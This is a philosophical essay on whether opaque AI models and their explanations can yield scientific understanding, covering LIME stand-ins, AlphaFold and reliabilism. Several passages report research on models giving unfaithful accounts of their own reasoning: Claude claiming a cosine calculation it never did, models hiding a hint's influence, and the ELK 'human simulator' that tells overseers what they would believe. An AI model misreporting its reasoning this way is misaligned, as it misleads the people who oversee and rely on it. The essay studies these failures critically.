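Beisbart replies to Sullivan that even a perfect link might explain nothing. He takes a network that correctly predicts a thunderstorm and writes its prediction as an argument: the temperature, pressure and so on have certain values now; the weather depends on them according to the network's function *f*; therefore there will be a thunderstorm. Even if the second premise is true and extremely well tested, people may be unable to tell whether it contains a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. By contrast, the builders of a conventional weather simulation know that it uses the laws of fluid motion, because they put them in.

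He then says that to understand why something happened, a person must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to use it, for instance to work out what would have happened if the air had been drier. Someone who has only trained and run a network usually fails the first condition, because she does not know whether the network contains an explanation. She may trust that it does, but this does not give her the explanation, just as trusting that Berta knows where the party is does not tell anyone how to get there.

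Beisbart's complaint that Sullivan does not consider explanations of how things actually happen is a little unfair, since she discusses them at length in connection with Schelling. But her account of the mole network does not really supply one. The network helps doctors see which moles are dangerous and why they should remove them, but its accuracy does not help explain why the cells became cancerous. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan has since compared machine-learning models in science to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they are about. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Schelling knew what his model left out, and scientists who use a machine-learning model may not.

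Boge and de Regt's account of understanding also counts against Sullivan's view, though they do not set out to answer her. They hold that scientists understand something only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. For example, anyone who knows the gas laws can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. If a network's features are unintelligible, more evidence that they match the world will not give anyone this ability.

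None of these philosophers thinks the situation is hopeless. Beisbart allows that networks may contain explanations, and describes how people can get causal information from a model by running it many times. In a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, a machine-learning model (not a neural network) reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when its input included the human influence on the climate. This supports the claim that people caused at least part of the warming. The researchers didn't have to examine the model's inner workings, but they did have to know enough about the climate to be sure that they had not overlooked another cause.

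Sullivan is right that people can learn from a model they cannot read, though what they learn this way is usually less than an explanation, as her critics argue. The critics' point matters more for the difference view. But it concerns what scientists know at present, and Beisbart himself concludes that it is up to people to investigate further.

### Carter's legibility problem

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), Carter worries less about what is inside AI models than about the scientific knowledge they will produce. He fears that its concepts will not map onto human ones, and that it will perhaps be written for other AI systems to read. He again uses chess as a comparison. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers, and for a while a person and a program together played better than either alone. After AlphaZero, he says, a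 human partner added nothing. He expects the same in science, where people and AI have only begun to work together. The change could go further there, because a scientific revolution changes the concepts that scientists use, whereas a chess program cannot change the rules of chess.

He anticipates the objection that big data and opaque computer methods mean this is nothing new. He answers that until now, human scientists still decided which questions were worth studying. Even metformin, whose mechanism scientists did not understand, came out of a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. AI scientists would have no reason of their own to keep to human categories.

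This is a real change, but it doesn't quite support Carter's argument, because whether people can read an answer is a separate matter from who chose the question. People chose to ask how proteins fold, and they still cannot state the rule that AlphaFold2 uses. An AI system could also choose its own question and answer it in plain English. OpenAI's AI-written mathematics, for example, was readable enough for people to find the sign error. Carter's evidence that AI systems will develop a science of their own is also thin. He mentions Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that started in January 2026, where some agents stopped using English, but he admits that their output was closer to "AI slop" than to science.

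Carter also claims that people cannot use discoveries they cannot interpret. Metformin is a counterexample, and so is the chess player who memorises a computer's move without knowing why it is good. People do need to be able to state what a discovery recommends before they can use it. A regulator can approve a tablet whose mechanism is unknown, but not a result that nobody can turn into a tablet. If Carter means only this, he is right, and his practical proposals make sense. He wants archives for AI-generated findings and separate AI systems to explain them to people. He also says that legibility is a matter of degree, which fits the continuity view.

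### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Carter thinks breakthroughs may require some loss of legibility. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, tries to prove the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of large language models are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture. Cheng argues that if someone could fully explain such a model, by writing down readable rules that describe what it does with every possible input, those rules would amount to an expert system. Expert systems were the dominant kind of AI in the 1980s, and programmers built them by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into "if this, then that" rules. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no set of readable rules can fully describe a language model.

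Cheng's argument uses the term "expert system" in two senses. In the third step, it covers every possible set of readable rules, but the evidence that expert systems are weak concerns only the ones people built by asking experts what they knew. That evidence shows that experts could not put all their skill into words and that programmers could not make up the difference. Rules extracted from a language model would have a different origin, and if they described everything the model did, they would be exactly as capable as the model. Cheng has to prove, rather than assume, that such rules would share the weaknesses of systems from the 1980s.

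A second problem is that "readable" is ambiguous. If it means that a person can read each rule, then a complete set already exists, because the program and its weights consist of multiplications and additions that anyone could do by hand. If it means that a person can take in the whole set, Cheng is probably right that no such set exists for a large language model. But that is a claim about length, and expert systems don't establish it either, since some of them had thousands of rules.

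Even if no set of rules that a person could survey covers everything a model does, each of its valuable abilities might still be explainable, just as every town might be mapped in a country too big for one map. The pendulum network's ability to predict was valuable, and two familiar constants accounted for much of it. Cheng grants that partial and approximate explanations of language models have scientific value, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the valuable part and the unexplainable part are the same.

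Cheng also argues that AI could not help people learn what a model has learned. One argument is that a language model could not explain itself, because Gödel showed that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. But Gödel's theorem is about which statements a system can prove, and programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own complete code. Cheng's other argument is that a larger AI could not explain a smaller one, because someone would then have to explain the larger one. But Simon and Zou used one network to interpret another, and a biologist can check what they found about the Nudix box just by looking at the protein.

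The observation behind the argument, that some skills cannot be put into words, is more convincing. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", and the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a butcher who always finds the gaps between the bones with his knife. No manual could list the right cut for every ox, angle and blade, so an apprentice has to learn by long practice. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero in a similar way, by studying examples without being given a rule. But the story is about 2,300 years old. If butchers already had reliable skills that they could not put into words, then finding such skills in a language model is not enough to make its opacity a new kind of problem.

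## Is a simplified account of an AI model like popular science?

Most people who want to know why an AI model gave a particular answer will rely on a simplified account, which may come from a second, simpler model or from the AI model itself. Supporters of the continuity view can point out that the public has always learned about science from simplified accounts. But a physicist who explains the pendulum to the public starts from an accurate equation and can calculate how far the simplified version departs from it. If nobody can read an AI model, it is less clear how anyone would know whether a simplified account of it is good.

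### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

A stand-in model is a simple model that people fit to the outputs of a complex one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published a well-known method for this, LIME, in 2016. It makes small changes to a case and records how the complex model responds, as Fleisher explains in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022).

Suppose that a bank's neural network gives each loan application a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends at 0.5 or above. Clara's application scores 0.4. LIME makes many copies of it with small changes, such as a slightly higher income or a slightly lower debt, and runs the network on each copy. It then looks for a simple formula *g* that comes close to the network's scores *f*. Errors on the copies most like Clara's application count for more:

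choose *g* to minimise the sum, over all copies *z*, of closeness(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

The result might be

score ≈ 0.4 + 0.03 × (extra income) − 0.01 × (extra debt)

with both amounts in thousands of euros. For someone in Clara's position, a thousand euros of income matters three times as much as a thousand euros of debt, and an extra 3,400 euros of income should be enough to get the loan. The formula may be badly wrong for someone whose finances are very different.

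People can score a stand-in by counting how often it leads to the same decision as the network. A stand-in that matches the network on 190 of 200 test cases has 95% agreement, which researchers call fidelity or faithfulness. LIME fits a new stand-in for each decision, while global methods fit a single one to everything the network does.

Even a crude approximation of a model can reveal a serious fault. One network distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very reliably. LIME's approximation showed that the network was relying on snow, which appeared in the training pictures of wolves. Anyone could then see that it would fail on a wolf standing on grass.

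### How 95% agreement can mislead

Now suppose the bank fits one global stand-in to its network and gets a simple rule: lend to anyone who earns at least 30,000 euros a year. The bank tests the rule on 1,000 applicants, 40 of whom are self-employed. Unknown to the bank, the network has learned to reject anyone with irregular income, so it rejects all 40. The rule would accept the 30 of them who earn more than 30,000 euros.

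| Applicants | Number | Same decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 960 | 940 | 97.9% |
| Self-employed | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The rule is wrong about three quarters of the self-employed applicants, but there are so few of them that this barely lowers the overall score. The other ten earn less than 30,000 euros, so the rule and the network both reject them, and the score counts this as agreement. But the rule rejects them because of their low income, while the network would have rejected them whatever they earned. If one of them finds better-paid work and applies again while still self-employed, the network will reject her again.

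Unlike a physicist with the pendulum, the bank has no accurate equation it can use to work out where the simple version will fail. It has to find the failures by testing, and it will find this one only if somebody thinks to check the self-employed separately. But the bank has one advantage over many scientists, because it can run the network on as many invented applicants as it likes.

### Are stand-in models idealisations?

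Some critics think that stand-ins provide only rationalisations. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher reconstructs their objection, a stand-in computes something different from the original model and sometimes gives different answers, so it probably does not provide much understanding of the original.

He accepts that stand-ins have both faults. A readable stand-in that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. But he denies that the conclusion follows, because idealised scientific models such as the ideal gas law have the same faults and people still learn from them.

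Fleisher describes three benefits that help to distinguish a useful idealisation from a plain mistake. A useful idealisation makes a model simple enough to grasp. It can show which factors don't matter by setting them to zero, as LIME does when it greys out the unimportant parts of a picture. It can also draw attention to the pattern people care about, such as the small changes that would get an applicant a loan. He treats these benefits as evidence, but not proof, that a distortion is useful.

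Fleisher considers an important objection in a footnote. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a more accurate theory as a special case, but nobody derives a LIME model from a theory of the network. He replies, following Strevens, that some good idealisations in science have no such derivation either. He is probably right that people can gain understanding without one. But a derivation also shows where a simplification will fail, and users of a LIME model have to find that out another way.

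Fleisher answers that people should judge stand-ins as they judge other scientific models, by their success. He admits that current methods may often do badly by this standard. Different methods frequently disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision, and some can be deliberately manipulated. He also thinks that a bank owes a rejected applicant the true reason. The rule about income would not give the self-employed applicants the true reason, despite its 95% agreement.

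### Rudin's alternative

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that, because of these failures, people should give up on such explanations where much is at stake and use models they can read from the start. If an explanation is right about the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is right in her case. Rudin concludes that this person can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

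Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*, a reply to Rudin, that scientists have never required their models to be strictly true. But not every distortion is acceptable. *SIDEs* gives the example of a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms spread much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption later had to be dropped.

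Critics of the nitrogen model could point to the five-kilometre limit because somebody had chosen it. In the bank's case, people can read the rule about income, but nobody chose to leave out irregular income, and no document records the omission. Sullivan is right that falsehood alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but Rudin's complaint is still a good one when nobody knows which parts of the explanation are false.

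Rudin's alternative depends on whether a readable model would be as accurate. She argues that it often would be, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require anything else. This is plausible for loans, where the data are a few dozen columns with names like "income" and "debt". It is much less plausible for recognising images or translating text, where many developers find that neural networks have a clear advantage. Nobody has a readable model that predicts protein structures as well as AlphaFold2. So her advice can prevent the problem in banks and courts, but it does not help with the scientific models that the difference view is mainly about.

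### When a model explains itself

Language models can also describe their own reasoning in ordinary English, which looks even more like popular science. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such description with the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They asked the model to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

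The researchers found two calculations running in parallel inside the model. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. They found no sign that the model had carried a 1.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the two accounts differ. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add without them. Its explanation therefore described a correct method that it hadn't used, and a reader who checked every step would find nothing wrong. The example doesn't entirely favour the difference view, however, because anyone could understand the two calculations once the researchers had found them.

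Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how common such mismatches are in 12 language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with ones that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. An AI judge then checked whether the written reasoning in these 10,276 cases acknowledged the hint.

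It did so in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, 53.9% when it was attributed to the professor, and 35.5% when the model was told it had chosen the same answer before. The exact figures are uncertain, since a second way of scoring the same cases gave 82.6% overall. The final answers, which may be all that a user reads, mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 28.6% of final answers and 87.5% of reasoning texts.

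Researchers disagree about whether these accounts improve with model size. Young found no strong relationship, but *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at rewriting a text so that their own verdict on it would change. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) disputes the measurements themselves, arguing that existing tests do not suit self-explanations and that asking a model to explain its answer may change how it reaches the answer.

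An explanation that leaves something out can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other AI models then acted as observers. They predicted what the first model would answer about a slightly different patient, once with its explanation and once without. The researchers scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

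(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve and kill the men.

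Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with a different model's explanation of the same answer. These replacements were less helpful, which suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack. But the difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, on scores of 30% to 36%. A model with no access to the first model's internal workings could therefore provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Much of an explanation's usefulness may come from a good guess about why anyone would give that answer.

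### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers may not be able to solve this problem by training models to explain themselves accurately. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system is a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, the network has to represent what is happening in the vault, including any tampering with the camera.

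The owners want to know what this network represents, so they add a component called a reporter, which answers questions using the network's internal state. They train it on cases where people are sure of the right answer. They hope to get a direct translator, which puts what the network represents into human terms. But they might instead get a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person would believe after watching the video. The reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" as follows:

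| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief took it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the thief has faked the video. People cannot supply reliable training answers for those cases, because the video fools them. In all other cases both reporters have the same loss, so the training data give no reason to expect one instead of the other. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator even has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

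The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions. One idea was to reward a reporter when its answers depend heavily on the network's internal state, since a human simulator needs to know only what the person would see. The center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this by using the internal state only as a source of random numbers to choose among the many stories that fit the video.

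Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would, and they assume a much tidier network than any real one. But their example is useful because the hidden fact, that a diamond is missing, is one everyone understands. So people could receive a false account of a model even if human concepts could express everything the model represented.

A popular science writer whose only critics were lay readers would be in a similar position to the reporter. She would learn to write what convinced them, and she would need to be accurate only where they could check.

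### Who can correct the account?

Popularisers also have expert critics. If a book about black holes contains a serious error, a physicist who knows the theory can point it out. But even a neural network's developers may not know what it has learned, so the nearest thing to an expert critic is a researcher who can experiment on the model with interpretability tools.

These tools also give simplified accounts. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through a "replacement model", which approximates the original's activations with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then tested their accounts by changing activations in the original model. For example, they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using the replacement model, they inferred that Claude first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. When they suppressed the Texas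 features in the original model and activated the California ones, it answered Sacramento.

They tested part of the addition finding in a similar way. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. A description that only sounded convincing would be unlikely to predict this result.

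Researchers have also used the tools to catch false accounts that models give of their own reasoning. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. It claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it. Catching such an account is much like a physicist correcting a careless popular book.

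But the tools could do this only some of the time. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Understanding how the model handled a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work. Researchers also have no agreed way to check whether an account is faithful. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

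The comparison with popular science is therefore weak in an important respect. A physicist corrects a popular book by comparing it with a theory she understands, while an interpretability researcher has to run experiments to find out what the model is doing, much as biologists did to find out where metformin acts. Supporters of the continuity view can still call this ordinary science, but they are then comparing simplified accounts of AI models to unfinished research rather than to popular accounts of what experts already know.

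### Illusions of understanding

People who receive an explanation may think they understand more than they do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn scientists about three illusions of this kind. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do, perhaps because a model predicts it with 97% accuracy. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, but are considering only those that AI tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its developers and its training data.

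Good evidence supports the illusion of explanatory depth, but much of it doesn't involve AI. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people said they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, though they had learned nothing else about it. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook what they could look up for what they knew. Students who answered test questions with the help of AI also overestimated their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that such illusions are not unique to AI. The other two illusions are risks that they expect to grow as AI tools spread through science.

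The evidence on explanatory depth supports the continuity view, since readers of popular science have presumably always tended to overestimate how well they understand it. But when people overestimate their grasp of relativity, physicists who understand it can show them what they have missed. If scientists overestimate their grasp of what a neural network has learned, there may be nobody who understands it better, and a whole field could share the mistake.

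Later results from Mayne and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Explanations from leading AI models sometimes misled every observer, as one would expect if a convincing account can create an illusion of understanding. On average, however, the explanations made the observers' predictions more accurate, so the understanding they provide is not all illusory. The observers were also AI models, and the study did not measure how well they thought they understood. A direct test would be to give scientists the same explanations and ask how confident they are before checking their predictions.

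## Can tested reliability replace someone who understands?

If explanations of AI models can mislead careful readers, scientists might do better to ask only how often the models are right. Philosophers call the general idea reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if nobody can say why the process works. Someone with good eyesight can know there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about retinas. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. If they are right, people can have good grounds for believing an AI model's outputs even if nobody can say what the model has learned.

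Durán and Formanek require evidence from reliable sources that a computation is reliable, but they don't require anyone to follow the computation. According to Koskinen, the sources they name are verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Programmers verify a climate simulation by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its output with past weather. They can also change a doubtful assumption to see whether the result still holds, look at how well similar simulations have done, and ask climatologists whether anything looks odd.

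A neural network offers less to check. Programmers can confirm that it multiplies and adds correctly, but nobody has written down equations describing its subject for the calculation to solve. Trust in the network must therefore rest mostly on comparing its outputs with known answers.

### What a test record supports

Suppose that a hospital tries a network on 300 scans that doctors have already diagnosed correctly, and the network makes no mistakes. It may still make mistakes later. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is

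0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A network that errs once in a hundred cases would get through 300 scans without a mistake only about 5% of the time. If the hospital's network does so, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no mistakes is 3 divided by the number of scans. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 scans without a mistake.

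Nobody has to know how the network works to do this calculation, which is the main attraction of reliabilism. But the calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. If the 300 scans came from 30 patients, with ten nearly identical scans each, the test would be equivalent to closer to 30 trials, and the limit would rise to almost 10%.

Relying on tested reliability also assumes that the test cases resemble the later ones. Suppose the network misreads every patient with a metal implant, and one patient in 200 has one. A random sample of 300 patients would include none of them about 22% of the time. The hospital would then see a perfect record and correctly conclude that the network errs in fewer than 1% of its cases. But at a clinic where a fifth of the patients have implants, the same network would be wrong at least a fifth of the time.

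In cosmology, researchers trained neural networks to estimate, from data on a single galaxy, how much matter a simulated universe contains. The estimates were accurate to within about 10%. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, however, networks trained on galaxies from one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. The simulations may differ in some important way, but this was hard to check because nobody knew what the networks had learned.

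Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives two reasons to expect such failures. Developers can often train many networks that do equally well on the test cases but behave differently elsewhere, and the test results give no basis for choosing among them. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that even a large test set includes only some kinds. Duede concludes that a track record alone can't justify relying on a network. This is too strong if the network will only see more cases of the kind people have tested, but scientists often want a network precisely for new kinds of case.

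### Thermometers, telescopes and experts

People have long relied on instruments they could not explain. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody had an adequate theory of how lenses bend light. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists defined pH, and early users of mercury thermometers trusted them because the mercury rose and fell with heat in a regular way. Duede gives these examples but does not think they settle the question for neural networks.

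A thermometer works because heat makes mercury expand, whether or not anyone understands why. A Geiger counter also relies on a physical process, in which a radioactive particle sets off a cascade of electrons in a gas and produces a pulse of current. No such process connects a protein in a cell to a neural network's prediction of its shape, because the prediction comes from a calculation. Computer simulations are calculations too, but their makers know which principles they have put in and can defend them. People can state a network's calculation but not the principle behind it, so Duede concludes that networks are not reliable in the way that physical instruments or simulations are.

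Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests comparing opaque AI to a human specialist instead. Most patients would need something like a medical education to follow their doctor's full reasoning, but they still act responsibly in relying on it. Duede replies that in such cases somebody can examine the reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but she assumes there is a proof that other mathematicians can check. As Hardwig argued, the chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Duede says that even if networks have reasons, nobody can evaluate them. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but in a new way, which will probably involve experimenting on the networks themselves.

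I find the comparison with thermometers better than Duede allows.

 

In January 1735 the naturalist Johann Georg Gmelin recorded about −84 °C in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. The reading was far too low, because mercury freezes at about −39 °C and shrinks as it does so. A physical process still connected the thermometer to the cold, but that did not keep the reading accurate. Gmelin needed to know the range over which his thermometer had been tested, and the user of a neural network needs to know the same about the network.

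A thermometer measures along a single scale, so a user can tell when she is near the end of its range. But a new case can differ from a network's test cases in thousands of ways, and she may not know which of them matter. This makes networks much harder to use safely, though it does not obviously make them different in kind.

### How well have people tested AlphaFold?

AlphaFold2 is probably the best case for reliabilism. Its main test was CASP, a contest in predicting how proteins fold that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and give the entrants only the amino acid sequences. The laboratories usually find the structures by firing X-rays at protein crystals, imaging frozen molecules with an electron microscope, or using magnetic resonance. Assessors then compare each prediction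 with the measured structure and give it a score:

score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program placed within one ångström of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within two ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If the percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 89.5. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was 92.4, and the organisers regarded anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. In the next contest, in 2022, many of the best entries built on AlphaFold2.

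The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its predicted distances to nearby parts of the protein would match measured ones. Google DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. Low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The program separately estimates how far to trust the position of one part of the protein relative to another, because it may predict the shape of each part correctly but get the angle between them wrong.

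These scores come from the same opaque network, so people have to test them too. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray data in a *Nature Methods* study. Many predictions matched the data very well. But even the parts with the highest confidence had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and roughly a tenth of these parts were too inaccurate for detailed work such as designing drugs. The researchers concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

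Most users take AlphaFold's predicted structures from the database and use them in their own research without checking them, according to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. In a 2023 project, for instance, Ren and colleagues used a predicted structure of the protein CDK20 to look for a drug molecule that would attach to it. They tested the molecules in the laboratory but did not measure the protein's structure. Such tests still give some indirect evidence about the prediction, since a molecule designed for the wrong shape will probably not attach.

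*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that computational reliabilism cannot explain why AI predictions of protein structures count as knowledge, because nobody can validate a prediction for a protein whose structure is unknown. This argument underrates the CASP contest, where AlphaFold2 predicted structures that its developers could not have looked up. Reliabilists care about whether the process that produces the predictions is reliable, and CASP tested that process.

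A better objection is that the proteins in the contest are not a random sample of the 200 million in the database. Laboratories can only measure proteins that suit their methods, and proteins that don't crystallize or keep a fixed shape may also be harder to predict. Even an error rate of 1% would mean two million wrong structures, and users would have only the confidence scores to help find them.

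### The AlphaFold trilemma

The same paper presents a trilemma, a set of three plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it is derivable from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, which means that it cannot be something that no human knows or has any way of finding out.

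The conflict arises because nobody can state the principle, if there is one, from which AlphaFold derives its predictions. If opaque principles cannot be scientific knowledge, then AlphaFold's untested predictions cannot be either.

The paper supports the claim about AlphaFold by pointing out that scientists treat AlphaFold's predictions much as they treat measured structures. Scientists have accepted other things before anyone observed them. Astronomers worked out where Neptune should be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and found it there in 1846.

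To support its demand that predictions be derivable, the paper compares AlphaFold to a lottery. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that her own ticket will lose. Similarly, knowing that AlphaFold is usually right would not give anyone knowledge of a particular protein. Astronomers, by contrast, know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive its return from a theory. The paper also imagines a guru with an excellent record of predicting Nobel-worthy discoveries, and argues that if her predictions counted as scientific knowledge, the committee ought to give her the prizes.

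The paper gives up the ban on opaque knowledge, although the ban is also intuitive. If a sealed black box fell from the sky, nobody would say that its contents had just become part of science. The paper draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that science can know something that no individual scientist has in mind. On his account, what science knows must be a proposition, come from a system that filters out falsehoods, and be something people or institutions can use in further work. A finding in a library book can meet these conditions while nobody is thinking about it. The paper goes further than Bird's examples and says that people need not have access to the finding. AlphaFold's principle of protein folding could then be scientific knowledge even if no human ever learns it.

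This is a large concession, and the principle does not clearly meet Bird's conditions. Reviewers and laboratories have filtered AlphaFold's predictions for errors, but they have not checked the principle, because nobody can state it. The paper also leaves open whether AlphaFold has found how proteins fold or relies on shortcuts that only give the right shapes. If it relies on shortcuts, the network may contain no principle of folding for science to know.

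It seems easier to give up the demand for derivability. The lottery comparison is weak because a ticket holder has no evidence about her own ticket, whereas AlphaFold's prediction depends on the sequence of the protein in question and comes with a confidence score for each part. Deriving a prediction from a good theory doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, later used the same theory to attribute an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity.

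If we give up the demand that someone understand, scientists can know a protein's shape from a well-tested prediction while knowing nothing about the principle behind it. Reliabilists can accept this, but the opacity remains. The paper says that strongly opaque scientific knowledge would have no obvious precedent, which is close to what the difference view claims.

### Who answers for the network?

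Koskinen thinks it is a mistake to concentrate on reliability, because science also depends on trust. She takes the distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier: people we trust can betray us, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Scientists cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work, so they have to trust that those colleagues did not invent data or cut corners, and that they made acceptable decisions about risk. For example, a toxicologist deciding how much evidence it takes to call a chemical harmful is also deciding whether to risk false alarms or missed dangers. Peer review and training reduce the need for trust, but people have to trust the reviewers as well.

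Instruments used to fit this account easily, because the engineers who understood a microscope could answer for its design. According to Koskinen, nobody can answer for what a neural network has learned in training. She mentions a small, brightly coloured sticker that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. When the sticker appears in a photograph, image-recognition networks classify the image as a toaster, almost regardless of what else it shows. A scientist would notice if her network labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible.

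Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI model could together form one "extended" agent who takes responsibility for both. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that a tool can become part of someone's mind, and that people do not normally monitor how their own memory works either. Koskinen answers that science has stricter standards than everyday life. Historians do not simply accept recollections as evidence, and scientists must justify their claims publicly, however they came to think of them.

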